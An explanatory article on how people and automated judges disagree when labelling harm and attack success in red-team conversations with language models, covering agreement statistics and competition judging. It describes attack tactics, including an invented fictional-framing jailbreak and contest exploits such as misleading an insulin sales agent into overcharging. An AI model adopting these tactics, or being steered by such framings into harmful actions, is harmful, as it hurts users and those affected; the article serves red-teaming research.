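# Rater disagreement in judging harm and success in red-team conversations

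## What exactly is being labelled in a red-team conversation?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace it to military war-gaming, where a "red team" had to think like the enemy to expose flaws in an operational plan. The practice then spread to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) have adopted the name and the idea, but their red teams mostly attack by talking to the model and trying to make it produce something harmful, such as an insult, an invented news story or advice on hurting someone. The transcript of such an attack is called a red-team conversation.

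After a red-team conversation, someone must decide whether the model's answers were harmful and whether the attack succeeded. Attackers, outside reviewers, subject experts and automated judges (programs that label responses) often reach different decisions about the same text. Some of these differences reflect real disagreement about harm, but others arise because raters interpret the question "was this harmful?" differently, so they can disagree even if they share the same values.

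### How a transcript becomes training data

Laboratories red-team their models partly to assess the models' current safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how internal and external red teamers tested two voice models before any safety training, then twice more as the safeguards improved. The developers used the early findings to decide which risks to work on first.

Transcripts are also used to train models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. After each message from the attacker, the model produced two answers, and the attacker selected the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a second model, called a harmlessness preference model, to predict these pairwise choices. It takes the conversation so far and a response, and outputs a number that is higher for responses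 attackers would find less harmful.

The researchers used that number in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant drafts sixteen answers and the system passes on only the two with the best harmlessness scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rejection sampling costs extra computing at every reply, whereas RLHF costs it up front, during training. (An assistant that refuses everything is harmless and no use to anybody, so the same preference model also learned from choices about helpfulness.)

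No one in this chain defined "harmful". Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept complex and subjective, and left each attacker to decide what it meant. The score therefore reflects whatever the people making the choices understood harm to mean.

### One conversation, five judgments

In an invented example, an attacker writes down her plan beforehand, which is to get the model to help her frighten an elderly neighbour into selling her house cheaply. She first asks outright for a letter that will frighten the neighbour into selling. The model declines and offers to draft a polite purchase offer instead. Next she asks what elderly homeowners tend to worry about, and the model lists repair bills, stairs and living far from family. Then she says that she is writing a comic play and needs the letter that the villain sends to the widow next door. The model writes a letter that warns of singing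 badgers under the floorboards and a curse on the boiler. All of it is absurd except for one line urging the widow to sign before she speaks to her children.

A rater could fairly label the three turns like this:

| | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | Yes | Not on its own | Depends on whether the play is real |
| Did the model comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
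| Is the response harmful? | No | Not on its own | One line of it, perhaps |

Two more judgments concern the transcript as a whole: whether the conversation is harmful taken together, and whether the attacker succeeded.

A label on the request describes only the user's words, and it is a poor guide to what the model did. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven models and compared each prompt's label, malicious or benign, with a label for each response. The two matched on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, and most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that received safe answers. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Part of this gap arises because the label on roughly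 five in six of the malicious prompts meant "prompt injection", text that tries to override a model's instructions but need not ask for anything dangerous.

Raters also disagree about requests considered on their own. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) rechecked prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and reversed the original safe-or-harmful label on 27.5% of them. The rate of reversals from safe to harmful was 18.7% for adversarial prompts, which tend to disguise their purpose, and 7.0% for the rest. The comic play in the example is this kind of disguise, unless she really is writing one.

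Raters need context to judge a response. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, judged each response relative to the user message just before it, because the same supportive phrasing can be fine after a small complaint and dangerous when the user is at acute risk. For the list of homeowners' worries, raters also need the opening request, which makes the list look less innocent than it does beside the question that prompted it.

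Compliance is whether the model did what the user asked. The second turn shows that a model can comply without harm, but raters must also decide what counts as not complying. Outright refusal is only one way not to comply. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) distinguishes refusal, prevention and redirection as safe responses to a harmful request. Under the labelling rules in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a warning or refusal phrase does not cancel usable help elsewhere in the same answer. A model can also appear to comply without giving the help requested. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that agrees to a bomb-making request but then gives a recipe for a sauce, which they counted as a failed attack.

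Wan and colleagues separate compliance with the instruction from harmful consequence, and weigh the two according to the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an attack succeeds if the response gives steps toward the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news or insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke does not count. By that standard the badger letter is a failed attack or close to one, though the line about the children might sway a strict rater. Annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) graded the model's intent and compliance and disregarded whether the content was accurate or feasible, so the same letter could score near the top on a scale like theirs.

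A verdict on a whole conversation needs a rule for combining the turns. Ganguli and colleagues used the preference model to score each assistant reply given the preceding conversation, then took the lowest score as the score for the conversation. Under this rule, one bad reply determines the score however good the others were, though using the mean gave much the same results. The labelling instructions in *AICompanionBench* (2026), another work on companion chatbots, instead call for a single verdict on whether a conversation is safe "overall". A rater following them may give the model credit for its first refusal, or may read the list of worries and the line about the children together and judge that they amount to a short guide to pressuring a widow.

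Success is the only one of the five judgments that refers to what the attacker was trying to do. In the Anthropic study, each attacker rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 to 4. The attacker's rating is a self-report, but an independent reviewer, someone who judges a conversation that another person conducted, can answer the same question. The two can both read the transcript correctly and still give different ratings. In the example, the attacker might give herself a 3 because the model refused at first and then wrote her letter two messages later. A reviewer who never had to get past that refusal might give a 1 because the letter is only about badgers.

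Researchers usually summarize such judgments as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the chosen judge counts as successful. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported one. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave no definition.

Asking raters about each thing separately does not always solve this problem. Ganguli and colleagues also had participants rate how harmful and how actionable the responses were, saw no clear signal in the answers, and did not report them.

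### What each label format loses

A yes/no label is quick to give and easy to count, but it doesn't record severity, so a letter with one manipulative line and a letter with ten get the same "yes". It also forces raters to choose "yes" or "no" for responses that fit neither. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* uses separate labels for uncertain cases and for answers that degenerate into repetition, so its refusal rate and harmful-compliance rate need not add up to 100%.

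Graded scales preserve differences in severity, provided that raters use the points alike, but a single point can have two meanings. On the 1-to-7 safety scale in *AICompanionBench*, 1 means extremely safe, 7 means extremely unsafe and 4 means "difficult to tell". A rater who is sure that the harm is moderate and a rater who has no idea will both enter 4. Computing a success rate also requires converting the scale back to yes or no, and the result depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues had a language model score 1,040 responses for harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score, as some published work does.

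A pairwise choice does not require the rater to set a cutoff for harm, which is a large part of its appeal when nobody has defined harm. However, it does not record how harmful either response is. An attacker who sees two harmless answers still has to pick one as the more harmful, and the resulting record looks just like one from a choice between a mild answer and an appalling one. A preference model trained on such records can rank responses, but the records do not show where harm begins.

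Checklists record the kind of harm but not its degree. Reviewers in the Anthropic study could attach up to two of twenty topic tags to a transcript, and they used "Other" often enough that Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether any fixed list could be complete. *AICompanionBench* allows only one of nine categories, so a labeller who sees both manipulation and verbal aggression has to leave one out.

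Longer checklists also make agreement harder to measure. Suppose one rater ticks hate speech, bullying and violence, and another ticks hate speech and discrimination. They share one of the four tags used, an overlap of 0.25. In *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Moons and Vandervieren (2025) discuss this overlap measure and propose another that also counts boxes both raters left empty as agreement. On a list of twenty tags, the same two raters then match on 17 boxes, or 85%, before any correction for chance. Moons and Vandervieren acknowledge that each user has to decide whether a shared blank deserves as much credit as a shared tick.

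### Agreement beyond chance

Correcting for chance matters just as much for yes/no labels. Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts and each marks 35 attacks as successful, with 25 marked by both. They agree on those 25 successes and on 55 failures, so their raw agreement is 80%.

Raters who handed out 35 successes at random would agree fairly often too. Both would say "success" with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 and "failure" with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, which makes 0.545 in all. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure of chance-corrected agreement, compares the agreement that raters reached beyond this level with the most they could have reached:

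kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that studies can't be compared without correcting for chance agreement, because it varies with the number of categories and how common each one is. They also caution that two observers who share a prejudice will agree with each other and may both be wrong.

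Now suppose successful attacks are rare, as they usually are against a well-defended model. Each rater marks only 5 of the 100 transcripts as successful, with 2 in common.

| Successes marked by each rater | Shared successes | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 80% | 54.5% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2 | 94% | 90.5% | 0.37 |

Raw agreement has risen by 14 points, but kappa has dropped by a third because the raters now do badly on the label that takes some judgment. Each rater called five attacks successful, and the other agreed on only two of them. Artstein and Poesio show that when positives and disagreements are both rare, kappa is close to this share (2/5, or 0.40, in the example).

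Statisticians have argued over whether that is a flaw. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* presents critics' objection that kappa depends only on how often raters use each label. If nearly every case does belong to one class, two competent raters get no credit for recognizing this. The critics also find it unrealistic to model chance as though raters always guess. Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified, because two people who labelled almost everything "failed" without reading it would also agree more than 90% of the time. Their view seems more useful for red-team transcripts, since the rare label is the one people are looking for.

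The choice of agreement statistic makes a visible difference in real data. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.664. Mishra and colleagues also report a variant of kappa that adjusts for rare labels, in effect by fixing chance agreement at 50% for a two-way choice. It gives 0.851 for the same labels.

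Cohen's kappa works for two raters, while Fleiss's kappa handles more by counting the pairs who agree. If three reviewers read a transcript and two of them call it a success, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the transcript contributes one third. The average over all transcripts is the observed agreement, and chance agreement is calculated from each label's share of all ratings. The kappa formula then applies as before, but the minimum possible value changes to −0.5 with three raters.

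Neither measure knows anything about order. On a 0-to-4 scale, 3 against 4 counts as a full disagreement, the same as 0 against 4. Krippendorff's alpha repairs this with a distance between scores, which the researcher chooses:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same transcript. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores drawn from the whole pool. Suppose two raters score ten transcripts. Both give 0 to three of them, both give 4 to another three, and they differ by one point on the other four (0 against 1 twice, 3 against 4 twice). If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is 0.42. If the distance is the squared difference, alpha is 0.94. If the four disagreements had been 0 against 4 instead, alpha would be 0.24 with either distance. Alpha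 can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which is useful when no rater has read every transcript. Artstein and Poesio point out that different distances give different values for the same data, so an alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

Researchers often describe these coefficients in words, usually taken from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Moons and Vandervieren note that the scale is based on personal experience rather than evidence, and that it doesn't account for the number of raters, categories or items in a study. Content analysts, who code texts for research, are usually much stricter. They treat 0.8 as good reliability and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8.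 The kappa of 0.56 above is therefore "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by the content analysts' standard.

A small sample can also make a kappa's grade unreliable. In a worked example with three teachers marking six students' answers, Moons and Vandervieren obtained a kappa of 0.69, which is graded "substantial". When they resampled the data to estimate how much the kappa could vary, the highest grade they could support with 95% confidence was "fair".

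## Do attackers judge their own success as independent reviewers do?

Ganguli and colleagues asked attackers and reviewers the same question, and the two groups disagreed about many attacks. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another, so attackers judging their own work can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

### The review study

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States carried out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Their task was to make an assistant "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They had a short list of sample topics but no definition of harm. The researchers assigned attackers to models at random, without telling them which model they were talking to. The twelve models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types: a plain language model, one prompted with examples of helpful, honest and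 harmless behaviour, one with rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF.

The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Their ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. They reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues suspected that these self-reports might vary with the type of attack and the attacker's background. They drew a random sample of 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers read each transcript and answer the same question as the attacker, on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa for all four raters, including the attacker, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure. Also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55, the highest figure they obtained.

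They summed this up as "poor to fair" agreement, which is harsher than the usual labels. On the Landis and Koch scale, 0.32 is fair, but 0.49 and 0.55 are both moderate. (Content analysts would reject all three.)

Part of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 probably comes from near misses, such as an attacker's 4 against a reviewer's 3, which no longer count as disagreements after the split. If attackers favoured the ends of the scale and reviewers chose less extreme ratings, there would be many such cases. Krippendorff's alpha would have roughly indicated how many, but Ganguli and colleagues did not report it.

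The two yes/no figures allow a rough estimate of how well attackers matched reviewers. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. Fleiss's kappa depends on the average agreement across all pairs, so if chance agreement was about the same with and without the attacker, the four-rater figure of 0.49 is the average of 0.55 for two reviewers and about 0.43 for an attacker and a reviewer. The study gives no margins of error, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. At face value, attackers agreed with reviewers somewhat less than reviewers agreed with each other, but most of the disagreement would remain if reviewers did all the rating.

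Even that gap may have another cause. The reviewers all came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and shared a chat channel where they could ask the researchers questions and compare examples, which may have given them a common standard. Of the 324 attackers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were not part of this group.

The coefficients also don't show how the two groups' ratings differed. Attackers could have been more generous than reviewers, harsher, or just erratic, and any of these would lower kappa.

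### Why self-reports might drift

Ganguli and colleagues did not test why attackers and reviewers disagreed, but their description of the work suggests some possible reasons.

Pay may affect how attackers rate their own success. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, whatever ratings they gave, so they had a financial reason to hurry but not to exaggerate their success. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one target after another, each time with a different first letter. The researchers considered these attacks low in quality. The workers who wrote them may also have rated carelessly, but this is a guess.

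About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so one person's rating habits could affect hundreds of conversations. The researchers reran their main comparisons with a separate baseline for each attacker, and the results held. The separate baselines correct for an attacker who always rates high, but not for one whose standards change over time.

Attackers also know what they wanted from the model. An attacker who wanted a workable scam and got a clumsy one might rate the attempt a 1, while a reviewer who sees any help with fraud rates it a 3. An attacker who finally gets a mild insult from a model that kept refusing might instead rate the attempt higher than a reviewer would. The study measured neither effect.

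Attackers and reviewers may both lack the expertise to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some attackers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether these people knew enough to judge the answers. The reviewers were crowdworkers too, so they might all agree that a recipe looks dangerous and be wrong. Personal information is also hard to judge. In a cluster of 916 attacks that sought details such as addresses, some of the addresses the assistant supplied did not exist. An attacker who believed such an address was real would call the attack a success, but a reviewer who looked it up might not. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting attackers mark conversations that only an expert could evaluate.

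Defining harm in the instructions may change the attacks as well as the ratings. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some of the instructions lacked a definition of harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The researchers then had a language model adapt five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, and had an automated attacker follow the adapted versions in 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded less often under instructions that defined harm and more often under instructions that gave examples. The same automated judge scored every attack, so a stricter judge cannot explain the difference. However, the definitions did not vary independently of the rest of the instructions, so some other feature of those five sets might explain it.

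### How the choice of measure changed a conclusion

Ganguli and colleagues also measured success by the score the harmlessness preference model gave to the worst reply in each conversation. The two measures led to the same conclusions about two of the safety methods but not the third.

| Comparison | Attackers' self-reports | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model against plain model | No discernible difference | Little difference |
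| Rejection sampling against the other types | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, level with RLHF at the largest size |
| Larger RLHF models against smaller ones | No clear trend | Larger models harder to attack |

The abstract reports that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. That conclusion depends on the preference model's score, which RLHF had trained those models to maximise, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A model can raise its score by becoming less harmful or by learning other features the preference model rewards, and the score doesn't show which happened. Each RLHF model was also trained against a preference model of its own size, so the larger ones may simply have had better preference models to train against.

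Careless self-rating alone would not easily produce a flat trend. Each size of RLHF model received more than 2,200 attacks, and with that many ratings, random errors should shrink a trend rather than erase it. A change in standards could erase it if attackers who were getting little out of a model started to give themselves a 4 for a milder answer, but no one checked whether this happened.

The score does track something that attackers notice. Conversations that they rated as more successful tended to get lower harmlessness scores, although the scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating. Attackers also found rejection sampling, which relies on that score, hard to beat. (Ganguli and colleagues thought that these models were often harmless by being evasive.)

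The independent reviewers read only attacks on models with 52 billion parameters, so their ratings cannot show whether model size made a difference or help decide between the two measures.

### Asking attackers to predict other people's judgment

In an earlier Facebook study, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies over fourteen turns and labeled each reply as it came. They guessed how much of the population would consider the reply unsafe (almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half) rather than rating their own success. Three other people then verified the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labeled offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

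A question about what most people think has a correct answer in principle, because a survey could find it. Attackers answering it are also meant to set aside their own taste and the result they were hoping for. But a crowdworker may be wrong about what most people think, and three more annotators may make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues used only English speakers in the United States and warned that relying on agreement among verifiers could miss offence to minority groups.

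The agreement figures for this dataset, reported in an appendix, come from a separate task in which at least three new crowdworkers sorted each human or bot message into hate speech, personal attack, profanity or other offensive language. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for these categories and 0.53 for the choice between offensive and safe. Both figures measure how far these crowdworkers agreed with each other, not how often the verifiers upheld an attacker's label.

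Ganguli and colleagues described their low agreement as consistent with this earlier work. The closest figures are 0.53 in the earlier work and 0.55 among their reviewers. But the two groups of raters judged different things, offensiveness and attack success, and a message can be offensive even if the attack failed.

### Who decides in competitions and bounties

Public competitions need a firmer procedure for judging success, because prizes and rankings depend on it. In most of them, attackers still make the first claim of success by choosing what to submit, and a separate person or automated judge then accepts or rejects the submission.

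IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) shows how often annotators accepted attackers' claims of success. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology to look for cultural bias in four models. The specialists flagged 2,209 responses. Trained annotators, using a guide that covered what counted as harmful and how to treat borderline cases, accepted 1,335 (60%). In an online round with 308 participants, annotators accepted a similar share, 1,887 of 3,104 (61%).

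Attackers in Singapore had some reason to flag responses generously, since the scoring system encouraged them to cover many kinds of bias and to submit several prompts for each. The annotators checked only the successes that attackers claimed, so the figures don't cover harmful responses that attackers didn't flag. Without those responses, nobody can calculate a kappa to compare with the one from 2022.

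Larger contests use software to make the first judgment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, models that can operate software tools, to break their instructions. Depending on the task, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, three language models voted, or both methods were used. Entrants could appeal a failed submission to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute.

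These appeals could correct only wrongful rejections, because entrants were competing for $171,800 and had no reason to contest a verdict in their favour. When the organisers read some of the accepted submissions, they found several that satisfied the wording of the rules but not their intent. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade, and an entrant had it repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another task was to make a sales agent knowingly charge more than the permitted $35 for a vial of insulin. An entrant told the agent that the new vials were ten times as concentrated, and it sold 1,250 at $350 each, treating that price as permitted. The automated judges passed both submissions. Before turning the winning attacks into a benchmark, the organisers filtered them with a stricter model judge.

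Other organisers divide the judging differently. For its contest at DEF CON 33, a hacker conference, Gray Swan kept the instant automated verdict but had its staff and guest security experts handle appeals after the event. Its rules exclude parody, which would have disqualified the badger letter. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that judges at an earlier public exercise called GRT 2 worked all weekend to evaluate every submitted report by hand. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* allow its organiser, the mobile industry association GSMA, to replace the judges or change the criteria without notice, and entrants cannot dispute the result.

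Amazon avoided self-reports by using programs as attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which five university teams built automated attackers and five others defended coding assistants. A code-checking tool first scanned the assistant's code for security flaws, and any flaw of at least medium severity made the attack a success. If the tool found none, three cybersecurity specialists voted on whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. Reading all the code would have been slow and error-prone, so they judged only whether the request was malicious. If it was, any code given in reply counted as a success, even if the code itself was harmless. The organisers also reduced a team's score if its successful attacks resembled one another, to discourage the kind of repetition that Anthropic had seen.

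In *RedTWIZ* (2025), one of the attacking teams broke down its results. The tool accounted for most of the team's accepted attacks, and against one defender the specialists awarded the team no points. The team took this as a sign that the human evaluation was stricter, but that doesn't follow, because the specialists saw only conversations that the tool had already passed and were looking for a different kind of failure.

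Bounty programmes, which pay people to find weaknesses, also don't rely on attackers to judge their own success. In the Anthropic programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), attackers looked for a single method that would get past a model's safeguards on eight harmful questions. A language model graded the answers against rubrics, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. The attackers reported how long they had taken to develop the method but did not grade the answers. A rubric can make up for an attacker's lack of knowledge, in chemistry for example, if the person who wrote it knew the subject.

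Paying for success also affects how hard people try. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers recruited 127 remote workers to attack versions of GPT-5-Mini, offering a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of system and task. Attackers succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original model and 11.7% against a version with extra training. Adding an output monitor, and counting every attack it caught as a failure, reduced the rate to 7.1%. The workers made more attempts per task against the two better-defended systems, so they had not given up sooner. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had less reason to persist because they earned the same whether the model refused or the attack succeeded.

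## How much do raters agree, and why do reported figures differ so widely?

The Anthropic study's kappas of 0.32 to 0.55 look low compared with some recent results and high compared with others. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three annotators sorted 100 responses into harmful and non-harmful with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.97, which means they disagreed on only two responses. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a calibrated rubric, yet their intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters) was between 0.087 and 0.295. On one rubric item, they agreed less often than expected by chance, with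 an alpha of −0.203.

Other studies fall between these extremes. Van Doren and Ford (*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 2025) collected harm ratings for replies to attacks that used text or images. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (*Same Model, Different Weakness*, 2026) put the same attacks to newer models in English and Mexican Spanish. Annotators for *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a written safety policy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, 2026) asked whether an attack got a complete answer, while Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (*Who's asking?*, 2024) asked only whether the model had begun to answer or seemed willing to answer. Two other studies involve vulnerable users rather than attackers. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (*DistressBench*, 2026) had clinicians judge replies to simulated users in a suicidal crisis, and annotators for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked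 for signs of harm in conversations with companion chatbots.

| Work | Item judged | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* | Whether a response is harmful | 3 annotators | Yes/no | Fleiss's kappa 0.97 |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether a response fully answers a harmful request | 3 annotators | Yes/no | Fleiss's kappa 0.86 |
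| *CourtGuard* | Whether a response is safe under a written policy | 3 annotators | Safe/unsafe | Fleiss's kappa 0.786 on average, 0.475 to 1.0 by dataset |
| Ford and colleagues | Harm of a response to an attack | 9 trained native speakers per language | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.785 (English), 0.670 (Spanish) |
| *From Reliance to Overreliance* | Whether a specific behaviour occurs | Varying number per transcript | Yes/no for each behaviour | Median alpha 0.76 |
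| Rein and colleagues, final replies | Whether a reply meets a specific criterion | 3 clinicians | Yes/no | Fleiss's kappa 0.64 |
| Rein and colleagues, every reply | How safe a reply is | The same 3 clinicians | 3 points | Fleiss's kappa about 0.03 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of a mental-health response | 3 psychiatrists | 5 points | Intraclass correlation 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Van Doren and Ford | Harm of a response to an attack | 17 trained annotators | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.799 |
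| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Whether the model began or was willing to answer | Annotators | Harmful/safe | Alpha 0.415 |
| Ganguli and colleagues (2022) | Success of an attack | 3 crowdworkers, with or without the attacker | 0 to 4, or yes/no | Fleiss's kappa 0.32 to 0.55 |

### The question put to the raters

The two rows for DistressBench come from the same clinicians reading the same conversations. For the final reply, they checked criteria that another clinician had written for that conversation, such as whether the reply gave the number of a crisis line. They also rated 492 replies from throughout the conversations for safety and fitness to send. Kappa was 0.64 for the specific criteria, but about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. Rein and colleagues discarded both sets of general ratings. A lack of expertise can't explain the drop. Lopsided ratings may have contributed,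 but we can't tell how much from the kappas alone.

Raters also agreed much more on some of the specific criteria than on others. Kappa was 0.771 for criteria about crisis resources, which a rater can look for in the text, but 0.332 for whether the reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues tested whether subtle distress explained the low figure, but the clinicians agreed slightly less often when users stated their distress openly (74.0%) than when they hinted at it (79.3%). Quoting the user's own words in the criterion didn't help either. The remaining explanation was that the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it.

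JailMeter's annotators counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable information that fully satisfied the harmful request. Their kappa of 0.86 on a random sample of 100 is impressive because Huang and colleagues had already removed responses containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would have been easy to label. Huang and colleagues took the kappa as confirmation that their criterion was objective. It shows that three people can apply the rule alike, but the rule measures completeness. If a model gives half the steps of a dangerous procedure, all three annotators can agree that the attack failed and still think the answer harmful.

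A question that sounds simple can also produce poor agreement. Ghandeharioun and colleagues told annotators to mark a response "harmful" if the model started to answer or showed willingness to, and got an alpha of only 0.415. The label may have been part of the problem. A model had reworded the requests to make them less obvious, and about a tenth were no longer adversarial. The instructions required annotators to mark even a harmless answer to one of these "harmful", and some may not have done so.

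### Near misses and merged scale points

On a graded scale, measured agreement depends heavily on how the statistic treats near misses. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters used a four-point scale to judge the severity of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave the same score only a little over half the time, but were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time. Two people picking scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. On a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, individual raters' agreement with the others ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

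Partial credit for near misses can also make agreement look nearly perfect. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 for three psychiatrists who sorted 20 online posts into four levels of suicide risk. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by one level, so their raw agreement was 85% to 90%. An ordinary kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so these kappas must include partial credit. The paper also states that 20 posts are too few for a precise estimate.

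The Anthropic figure of 0.32 is a Fleiss's kappa, which gives no partial credit when raters choose nearby scores. The two multimodal studies reported alphas, and at least the 2026 one, by Ford and colleagues, used the ordinal version, which does give partial credit. Some of the gap between 0.32 and 0.785 therefore comes from the choice of statistic.

In Van Doren and Ford's study, 17 annotators gave 47,408 ratings to 2,904 responses without knowing which model had written each one. Those who rated a response 1, "not at all harmful", also marked whether it was an outright refusal. When refusals were charted separately as 0, the most common disagreement was between 0 and 1, meaning that raters agreed the response was harmless but differed over whether it was a refusal. This accounted for more than half of all disagreements for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which refused often. For Pixtral 12B, the most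 vulnerable of the four models, more than a fifth of the disagreements were at the severe end of the scale, where raters disagreed about harm.

Anyone calculating an attack success rate can merge scores of 0 and 1, since the attack failed either way. Merging them raises raw agreement but may not raise chance-corrected agreement, because nearly all of a cautious model's responses then have the same score.

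### Rare positives and mixed samples

DistressBench contains an extreme case of this problem. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a reply included a required disclaimer, for example that the chatbot is no substitute for professional care, but kappa was only 0.274. About 95% of the verdicts were "no", so the chance agreement used to calculate kappa was roughly 90%. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for lopsided labels, was 0.92 because its estimate of chance agreement was roughly 10%.

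Rein and colleagues consider AC1 the more faithful summary. But the same figures imply that when one clinician found a required disclaimer, another agreed only about three times in ten. Such low agreement on a rare label is a problem for red-team transcripts, where the rare label is the one that matters.

Rare harm also complicates comparisons between models. Ford and colleagues found that English-speaking raters gave identical scores 84.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.3% of the time for Pixtral Large. Yet alpha was lower for Claude, at 0.574 against 0.652. Only about 11% of the ratings for Claude were above "not at all harmful", compared with half of those for Pixtral. (Credit for near misses also helped Pixtral's figure.)

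Pooling responses from several sources can raise alpha even if the raters have not improved. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) explains that a varied collection has a wider spread of scores, so the same disagreements look smaller by comparison. Van Doren and Ford's overall alpha of 0.799 was higher than the alpha for three of their four models.

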